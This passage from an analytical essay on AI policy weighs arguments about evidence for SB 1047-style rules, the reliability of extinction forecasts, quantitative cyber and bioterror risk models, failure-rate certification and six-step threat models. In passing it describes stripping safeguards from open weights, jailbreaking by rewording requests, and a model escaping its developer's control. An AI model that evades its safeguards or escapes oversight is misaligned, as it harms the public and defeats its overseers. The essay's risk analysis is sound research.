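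The argument also depends on waiting doing less harm than acting too soon, a premise Casado doesn't defend. This is plausible for harms that start small and leave time to respond. Early internet worms, Casado's own precedent, were harms of this kind. They did damage, people learned from them, and governments changed their policies. The premise is much less plausible for a harm that could be very large the first time it happens, the kind SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

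### A narrower demand for evidence

In September 2024, days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and fifteen colleagues made a more limited demand in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They warned that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Like Casado, they wanted studies of marginal risk, but in the usual sense of risk beyond what existing technologies such as search engines already pose.

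Bommasani and colleagues also said that requiring developers to be more transparent would help people analyse the risks. They thought a registry of capable models might be useful, and they wanted an early warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of harm after release. They did not think current models necessarily posed devastating risks, but they expected much more powerful and risky ones in the near future. Casado would depart from the existing rules only after researchers understood the marginal risk, whereas Bommasani and colleagues would allow some new duties before then to help researchers understand it.

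They did not define "highly committal", but the phrase most naturally covers rules that are costly or hard to undo. A ban on releasing certain models would probably qualify, while a duty to register them probably would not. SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule, so their standard would not settle whether Newsom should have signed it. The standard would have been a reason to consider the bill's parts separately, as Lofgren and Eshoo partly did when they praised the reporting duties but opposed the bill.

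Bommasani and colleagues proposed that researchers and policymakers agree in advance on a blueprint that matches conditions to responses. For example, a demonstrated harm might lead to one rule and a new model capability to another. People who disagree about how likely a capability is could still agree on what to do if it appeared. Casper and colleagues called the steps towards this blueprint "unworkably vague" and pointed out that a taxonomy of risks, the first step, already existed. They worried that others could use such open-ended calls for study to delay legislation indefinitely.

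### A government that chose to wait

The US government had made this kind of decision about open model weights two months earlier. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, reported on whether the government should restrict models whose weights are widely available. According to Lofgren's summary in her letter to Wiener, the agency advised against restrictions "at this time" and said the government should actively monitor for risks.

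Lofgren cited the NTIA's advice as evidence against SB 1047, because she expected the bill to discourage open releases. The advice only partly supports her. The NTIA said that the evidence did not yet justify a restriction, without concluding that the risk was small, and it promised to keep monitoring. Waiting is also harder to defend for open weights, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. If monitoring revealed a serious danger, the government could restrict only later models.

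A decision to wait and watch depends on good monitoring, which has since become harder to rely on. In January 2025 President Trump overturned the Biden executive order on AI. Casper and colleagues warned a month later that this might permanently stall a Commerce Department proposal to make developers report on their models and computing power. The administration has also stopped CAISI, the department's testing centre, from publishing its assessments of models. The public now has less information from monitoring than the NTIA's advice implied.

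### Is the available evidence skewed?

Casper and colleagues make the main reply to the case for waiting. They argue that existing evidence about AI is biased, and that a government relying on it will systematically neglect some problems.

Selective disclosure is one source of bias in the evidence. Before 2020, the code and methods behind most leading AI systems were broadly available. Developers have since become more secretive, as Microsoft was about Bing Chat. Some evidence may never exist, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that a plaintiff could later cite in court.

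Suppose the villagers below the imaginary dam think there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a serious crack, and that an inspection would find such a crack nine times in ten. If the owner must publish every inspection, a clean report should lower their estimate to about 1 per cent. Now suppose he may keep the results to himself and would announce a crack only one time in ten. If the villagers hear nothing, they have learned almost nothing about the dam and should still put the chance at about 9 per cent, even though the same inspection took place.

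Another bias favours whatever is easy to measure. A developer can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group and check that the training worked. Subtler prejudices in the words and ideas that the model associates with the group are harder to detect and often remain. Casper and colleagues also cite a systematic study which found that many tests meant to measure AI systems' harmlessness mostly reflected how capable the systems were in general.

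Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is skewed towards dangers with precedents, as with the Challenger launches, and that researchers' interests influence what they study. A review of 100 prominent machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that the papers overwhelmingly emphasised technical performance over users' rights and ethical principles. Industry money also influences research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues cite another study, which found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken funding or awards from them.

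The point about disclosure is the most persuasive, because it gives a specific reason not to be reassured by a lack of reported problems. The point about precedent is weaker. Imaginary disasters also lack precedents, so a legislator cannot use the absence of a record to tell a real danger from a fanciful one. The biases may also run in different directions. A developer can profit from making its product sound frighteningly powerful, and a researcher who studies catastrophic risk has some professional interest in finding it. Casper and colleagues give good reasons to distrust the current evidence, but a legislator cannot tell from those reasons how large the risks are.

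### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They draw on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how business interests promoted doubtful science and complained of insufficient proof in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped with the company's campaign but later turned against it and called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

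Casper and colleagues print three unsigned quotations, which do sound alike, and invite readers to guess who wrote them. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from the letter that Lofgren and her colleagues sent to Newsom.

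But a demand for evidence isn't wrong just because its motive is bad or because it resembles something a tobacco witness once told Congress. The doctor's advice would have been good if he had been talking about a harmless food additive. It was bad because of what researchers already knew about smoking in 1965. The year before, after studies of very large numbers of smokers, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. There was no comparable body of evidence about mass casualties from AI when Lofgren wrote her letter.

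Casper and colleagues describe the people who call for evidence-based policy as a diverse group and warn readers not to draw conclusions from isolated quotations. They also accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules that restrict what developers may do, but not rules about how developers work and what they must document.

They are harsher about Bommasani and colleagues. Five of the seventeen had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. The article later acquired a note that some affiliations were missing, without naming them. This was a real failing, because a policymaker who knew of them might have read the article differently. Yet the article favours transparency, incident reports and perhaps a registry, all of which might have applied to those companies. A campaign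 to hide evidence would be unlikely to support such measures.

Motives matter most when the person who asks for evidence also controls it. Lofgren had no access to a developer's internal tests, so a reader can judge her argument on its merits. But a developer that opposes a disclosure law because there is too little evidence of danger may hold some of that evidence itself. The tobacco comparison fits this case best, since British American Tobacco had its own research department. The comparison supports making companies disclose what they know, though it doesn't establish that what they know is alarming.

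### What evidence reaches US regulators?

Calls for evidence come from across American politics. In a 2021 memorandum, the Biden administration told federal agencies to follow the best available science. The Trump administration withdrew the memorandum in 2025 and issued its own order on "gold standard science". In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied what people submit when agencies ask for evidence about AI. They collected public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. After removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

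Businesses submitted more of these comments than any other group, but they cited less than every group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses cited websites much more often than research, government documents or legal sources.

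One theory of regulatory capture is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to check. Tran and colleagues found little support for this theory in public comments alone. They see a conflict between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and the few sources businesses cite in their comments, and they suggest that the calls may be a way to delay regulation. Their data do not establish this, because the study treats businesses as one group and cannot show whether the companies calling for more evidence are the ones citing the least. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so some companies may rely on their associations to cite sources.

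Counting citations is also a rough way to measure evidence. A company would score nothing for describing an unpublished test in detail, and an advocacy group could score highly by citing ten weak papers. About 42 per cent of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Self-citation was common in every group, and 38 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of it. Preprints made up 64 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

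Regulators may receive good evidence and still not change a rule. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Commenters also choose what to submit, so a developer can leave out test results that would worry a regulator, and a study of the comments would not reveal the omission.

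## Can AI risks be quantified well enough for policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too speculative to guide governments. Other researchers have begun to estimate narrower harms, such as the yearly cost of ransomware attacks by criminals who use AI. These estimates vary widely in quality, so a legislator who receives one should ask how it was calculated.

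### What supports a probability of extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can attach probabilities to unique events, but they object to basing policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent is not a justification unless the forecaster can explain it.

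An insurer can explain its estimate of a driver's chance of an accident because the estimate comes from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20 per cent or so. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and lose control of it, which is what forecasters most need to know.

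A good theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the rate of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show how likely people are to lose control of it.

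Without records or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and "superforecasters", people who tend to have training in forecasting and do well at it, spent months giving estimates and trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor think it the best exercise of its kind and report these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

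| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The median estimates of the AI experts and the superforecasters differ by a factor of about eight. An AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differ by a factor of at least 100, and the organisers noted that few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor weren't impressed by the forecasters' written reasons either. Some forecasters speculated that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

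At least half of each group put the chance above 1 in 300, so these participants didn't think the idea absurd. That only describes their opinions, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the numbers mostly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI".

### Would a good track record help?

A government could perhaps rely on some forecasters' estimates of AI risk if they had a much better record than others, just as people trust a weather forecaster who has usually been right even if they can't follow her reasoning. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual ways of scoring forecasters hardly penalise someone who exaggerates rare dangers.

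Two common ways to score forecasts are the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, and the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Both know these probabilities exactly, but G never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that F outscores G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

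Let ε be G's minimum, which here is 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the events have a true probability below ε. For those events, F's expected advantage is proportional to ε with the logarithmic score and to ε² with the Brier score, so its average over all events is proportional to ε² or ε³. Luck affects the scores far more, since each forecast's score has a variance of about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed to detect an advantage is inversely proportional to the square of that advantage, so it is roughly 1/ε⁴ (10⁸) with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (10¹²) with the Brier score.

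An examiner can detect such exaggeration from a forecaster's record, given enough rare events and time to see how they turn out. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could, but their figures depend on F and G forecasting different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer. Suppose G gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1 per cent were right, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

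Nobody can test a forecaster with 300 questions about separate AI catastrophes and wait for the answers, and someone who judges coups or floods well may still judge AI badly. The lack of a reference class is therefore the main difficulty here too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the existing estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose the top of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom must justify their figures. A person could accept this view of the burden of proof without believing that the risk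 is small.

### What if the numbers are unreliable?

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give probabilities still make predictions, only in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and one legislator may take "negligible" to mean 1 in 100 while another takes it to mean 1 in a million. Numbers don't entirely solve this problem, because people can disagree about whether a given probability is high or low. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

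Stating probabilities can also help people find out why they disagree. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic in the next ten years at 1 in 10,000 and another at 5 per cent. A legislator asks how their estimates would change if a trial showed that a model could guide untrained people through the laboratory work. The sceptical adviser would go up to 1 per cent, and the worried one only to 6 per cent, because she already expects that result. Their estimates would go from 500 times apart to six times apart, so the trial would settle much of their disagreement. This is a good reason for advisers to write down probabilities, even if nobody should put the 5 per cent into a cost-benefit calculation.

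A reader who commented on the essay raised a more serious objection: if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is low. By the same reasoning, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident of their claim that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, which they promised to defend in a later essay. The reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is tiny, but asked whether those policies should also do some good if it is large.

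Another commenter pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers were certain that a space agency would deflect an asteroid, they would put the chance of an impact near zero, but cancelling the mission because of that forecast would be foolish. Similarly, a superforecaster who said 0.38 per cent may have assumed that governments would take precautions. A legislator needs to know how much a particular law would change the risk, which the tournament figures don't measure.

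Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a good argument against using a probability of extinction to justify drastic laws. They don't have an argument that the danger is small, and they don't conclude that governments should do nothing.

### Newer forecasts of narrower harms

Narayanan and Kapoor are more accepting of forecasts about nearer events that people can check, provided the events are meaningful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 per cent. But the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which is a poor measure of whether AI could do people's jobs.

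Later surveys have covered more specific harms and how they depend on what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models passed certain tests. The experts thought it would rise substantially.

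One of the conditions had already come true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most of the forecasters hadn't expected that until after 2030. If they were right about the link between the test and an epidemic, their estimate of today's risk should go up. Their mistake is also a reason to trust them less, although a biologist may be a poor judge of how fast AI improves and still know how hard it is to grow a virus. The forecasters underestimated AI here, which is evidence against assuming that they always exaggerate.

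The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to ask conditional questions. In its survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimated many AI harms separately for different speeds of AI progress. Comparing these estimates gives a rough idea of how much risk fast progress would add, which is closer to what a legislator needs than a single probability of doom.

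*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had a much larger panel. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks in three rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which people see how the rest of the panel answered and can revise their own answers. This is a reasonable way to decide which risks to study first, but experts can come to agree without learning anything new about the world. A larger panel reduces the effect of individual quirks but not of any bias the experts share.

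### Splitting a harm into factors

Another approach is to split a harm into parts, estimate each one from records, tests or expert judgement, and multiply the results.

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the yearly cost of AI-assisted attacks on water companies. In this invented example, 20 criminal groups each make two serious attempts a year. Each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of getting into the company's network. Once inside, the attackers have a 1 in 20 chance of cutting off the water, and each shutdown costs $50 million. The expected loss is 20 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × $50 million, or $10 million a year.

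Suppose each of the five figures could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If all five are three times too low, the true loss is about $2.4 billion, which is 3⁵, or 243, times the estimate. If all five are three times too high, the true loss is about $41,000.

If the errors are independent, they are unlikely to all go the same way. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the combined error grows with the square root of the number of factors, not the number itself. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 3 to the power of √5, or about 12, in either direction, so it ranges from roughly $860,000 to $117 million. That range is still wide, but the regulator can tell that a loss of billions is unlikely.

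The width of the range therefore depends heavily on whether the errors are independent, and often they aren't. An expert who thinks AI greatly helps criminals will tend to raise all five figures. If the analyst uses the same test of AI's hacking ability for several factors, a fault in the test affects all of them. The factors can also influence one another, because profitable attacks attract more criminals and heavy losses make companies improve their defences. Multiplying the factors also doesn't reveal whether the analyst forgot a sixth factor or a different kind of attack.

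### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI has made the most detailed public attempt to quantify AI risks. Its earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked eleven experts how much AI would help criminals to develop and use malware. It suggested that the models of the time might raise the likelihood of success by 5 to 10 per cent.

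In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues went on to model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They divided the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated the chance of each step assuming the previous one had worked. If three steps have chances of 50, 40 and 20 per cent, the whole attack succeeds 4 per cent of the time. If AI doubles the chance of any one step, the whole attack becomes twice as likely to succeed.

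Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without AI, using case studies, police and government data, and reports from security companies. To connect the risk to something measurable about a model, they chose two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. They then asked experts to estimate each factor in the risk estimate if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their answers with each other before giving a final set.

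This takes a lot of work. For ransomware attacks on small businesses alone, each expert had to give 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They combined the answers by repeatedly drawing values at random, taking all ten factors in each draw from the same expert. This was sensible because it preserves the kind of shared error that made the water estimate uncertain by a factor of 243.

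They couldn't repeat the exercise with human experts for the other eight kinds of attack, so they gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary experts and had it answer as each one. One human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

In the models, AI available in October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine cases. Expected losses fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because Claude predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Claude also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages, so part of the apparent fall came from the estimation method.

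The ransomware case for small businesses had estimates from both human experts and Claude, so it gives some idea of the error. Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. The human answers had problems too. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, which the expert had apparently ignored, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Some experts who disagreed with the rest of the group gave suitably wide ranges, but others were still confident.

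Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers had full use of a model's dangerous abilities and that defenders didn't respond to AI. All nine cases have a human attacker, so they leave out attacks that a model starts on its own. Nobody has yet checked the estimates against later incidents.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and suggest using them to compare risks and set priorities. In the water example, if the regulator has counted three times too many criminal groups, her estimates of the yearly loss with and without AI are both three times too high, but the ratio between them is still right. A comparison removes errors that affect both estimates equally, but not errors about how much AI helps, which are hard to measure.

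Even poor numerical estimates are easier to test than verbal ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method behind the nine models, argues that people learn little from a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase a risk, because it is hard to prove wrong. If an expert predicts that attacks on small businesses will double, others can challenge the figure now and later compare it with what happens.

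### Measuring the risk without AI

To say how much AI adds to a risk, researchers need to know how large the risk was before. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates of the yearly global cost of cybercrime. They ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and some came from companies that sell security products. The report's own estimate, based on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures on security spending, was about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

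A baseline that is uncertain by a factor of several is much better than one that is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. But a 20 per cent rise due to AI would still fall well within the interval, even though it would add about $100 billion a year, enough to reach the level at which some developers say they would need further safeguards. GovAI concludes that nobody could detect such a rise directly in the data. Anyone who waits for AI's contribution to show up in the cybercrime figures could therefore miss a very large increase.

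Rarer harms have even less of a record, so researchers have estimated them by assuming that AI gains a particular ability. Halstead and Righetti (2026) did this in GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* for worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread between computers and damage data. They assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the kind of exploit such a worm needs. Under this assumption, the median estimate in a small survey of security experts and forecasters roughly tripled for the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. The median estimate of expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

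GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used a similar method for epidemics. It considered a scenario in which AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a more realistic study of attacks also found a significant effect. In that scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The report estimates that this rise would cause about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that such an epidemic would kill roughly two million people on average. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

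These estimates are conditional and easy to misread. A newspaper could claim that AI will kill 10,000 people a year, when the report only estimates what would happen if AI had a certain effect on students. The 10,000 would also be an average, with no deaths in most years. The estimates are more useful for deciding what to test. If an ability would triple the chance of a $10 billion worm, a developer should find out whether its model has that ability, even if the true multiplier is two or five.

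Estimating the largest harms requires extrapolating furthest from existing data. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. To be catastrophic, an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, some 10,000 times the disruption of the worst cyberattack on a grid so far. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because the same physics applies to both, but nobody knows whether cyberattacks on power grids follow a similar pattern.

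### Bands and report cards

An assessor can give a range when a single figure would be misleading. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) proposes a method that borrows from the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers list the ways a system could fail and estimate the chance of each. The assessor examines an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. She traces how each might lead to harm, and also works backwards from possible harms to the conditions that would allow them. She then places each risk in a band for likelihood and another for severity, records her evidence and assumptions, and combines the results in a report card.

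Governments already use bands to rate risks that are hard to measure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says that precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate. It gives the example of Britain's National Risk Register, which plots dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact.

A probability band shows the uncertainty, and the written assumptions let outsiders see where they disagree. But the assessor still has to choose the band, and without good evidence on whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, a band of "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000" is as much a guess as a single number.

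Many of the researchers working on these methods admit that the methods are immature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. It explains that the older methods suit reactors and aircraft because engineers can specify most of the failures in advance, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model that people use in unpredictable ways. The paper calls Wisakanto's framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of its authors, as is Murray. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that researchers have barely studied when expert judgement can suitably replace missing data on rare, severe AI risks.

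### Certifying a failure rate

For AI systems with a much narrower job, a government can ask the simpler question of how often the system fails. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based on this failure rate. A public authority would decide what failure rate is acceptable and what conditions the system must cope with. The developer would then test the system on a large random sample of those conditions and calculate an upper limit on its true failure rate. The system would pass if that limit were below the acceptable rate. The tester wouldn't need to see inside the system.

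Their example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. The authority might list glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise as conditions to test. The tester multiplies the chance of failure under each condition by how often that condition occurs, then adds the results. If glare affects 1 per cent of driving and causes a failure 1 time in 1,000, it contributes 1 in 100,000 to the total. If noise is always present and causes a failure 1 time in a million, it contributes a tenth as much, so the developer should work on glare first.

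This answers the complaint by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West that developers set their own thresholds, because the authority must publish the acceptable rate before the test begins. But a very low rate is hard to prove. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the formula they use for sampling error, a tester would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images to get an error below one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence. At a million images a second, that would take some 73,000 years. An error below 1 in 1,000 would require about 2.3 million images. The method is therefore practical for modest failure rates but, for now, impractical for the one in their example. Levy and Perl have not yet certified a real braking system.

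They also state that a certificate would not cover conditions outside the agreed list, "black swan" events or deliberate attacks. Their method assumes that errors follow a particular statistical pattern, but language models' errors often don't follow it when the tester adds random typing mistakes. They cite research in which small changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

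The exclusion of attackers matters most for the catastrophes that frontier AI bills address. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to only 1 in 10,000 random rewordings of a request. A careless user will almost never get that help. Someone who tries 10,000 random rewordings has a 63 per cent chance of getting it at least once, and a skilled attacker wouldn't choose them at random. The certificate could therefore be accurate about ordinary use but tell us very little about the risk of terrorism. It would be even less informative about the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, because nobody can list the conditions under which that might happen, let alone sample them.

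### Which numbers can a government use now?

A government can use a measured failure rate to help decide whether to approve a system with a defined job, such as reading scans or detecting pedestrians, if someone has specified what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable. The rate applies only to the conditions in the test.

Frequent crimes such as phishing and ransomware have enough victims that the total damage can be estimated to within a factor of several. Models like those of Murray and colleagues can then help decide which attacks to defend against first. They can't yet show how much of last year's damage was due to AI, or whether a new model would push the damage past a fixed dollar limit.

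For an AI-assisted epidemic or a computer worm that causes $10 billion in damage, the useful estimates are conditional. They can justify testing for a particular ability and indicate roughly how much worse things would be if a model had it. The yearly probability of either event is too uncertain to trigger a law, because reasonable changes to a few assumptions could raise or lower it by a factor of ten or more.

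No current estimate of the probability of extinction, or of losing control over a very capable system, is good enough to use in a cost-benefit calculation. These estimates record how worried various people are. A legislator may reasonably consider that worry, as she would any other expert opinion, but the precision of a figure like 0.38 per cent adds no information.

A legislature that acted only on reliably quantified AI risks would regulate faulty braking systems and perhaps ransomware, but not the harms that could kill the most people, such as epidemics and loss of control.

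## What makes a threat model developed, and which AI risks have one?

When nobody can supply a reliable probability, a legislator can still ask for a threat model, a step-by-step account of who could cause a harm and how. But such an account is easy to invent, even one that describes every stage of a plague that begins with a chatbot, so the legislator needs a way to tell whether researchers have checked the stages.

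### A test with six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted a test of this kind from computer security to judge whether releasing a model's weights adds to the risk of misuse. Some of them are well-known critics of weak evidence, so their test is a fair guide to what a sceptic would accept. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote the essay against extinction forecasts, and Rishi Bommasani was the first author of the call for science-based policy.

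One of their own examples is the use of AI to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The six steps, with their answers for this example, are:

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who make images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Describe the existing risk. People had long used Photoshop for this, and someone had already used a bot on the messaging service Telegram to make over 100,000 such images with older techniques.
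3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk. Users can adapt an open model to produce images of one particular person, which makes the job much easier for non-experts, and there have been several real cases.
5. Say how easily people could defend against the new risk. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Authorities could still act against people who distribute models tailored to this purpose.
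6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have better safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. Their answers include no probabilities, but a legislator could still use them to decide where a law might work. For example, a ban on distributing the tailored versions might help, even though it is too late to ban the release of image models.

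People most often leave out the comparison in the fourth step. A model's ability to explain how a dangerous virus spreads is not alarming if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues applied their test to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. In the study of biological weapons, they marked four of the six steps as missing. They added that an incomplete study wasn't necessarily wrong, but it couldn't show by itself that open models had made things worse. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what people could already do.

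An analyst can complete all six steps and still be mistaken, because the test checks whether an analysis is complete, not whether it is correct. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of, and that it doesn't weigh the risks of an open release against the benefits. They also left out the possibility of an AI takeover, which they called speculative.

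The answers can go out of date too. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding flaws in software. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, and that more capable models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Because they wrote those assumptions down, a reader in late 2026 knows what to check before relying on their conclusion.

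A threat model is developed when someone has answered all six questions with evidence that others can examine. It can be well developed on some questions and underdeveloped on others, as the threat models for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control all are.

### Biological misuse: a trial with 153 novices

The most discussed biological threat is an untrained person who wants to cause an epidemic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would help someone like this with the laboratory work.

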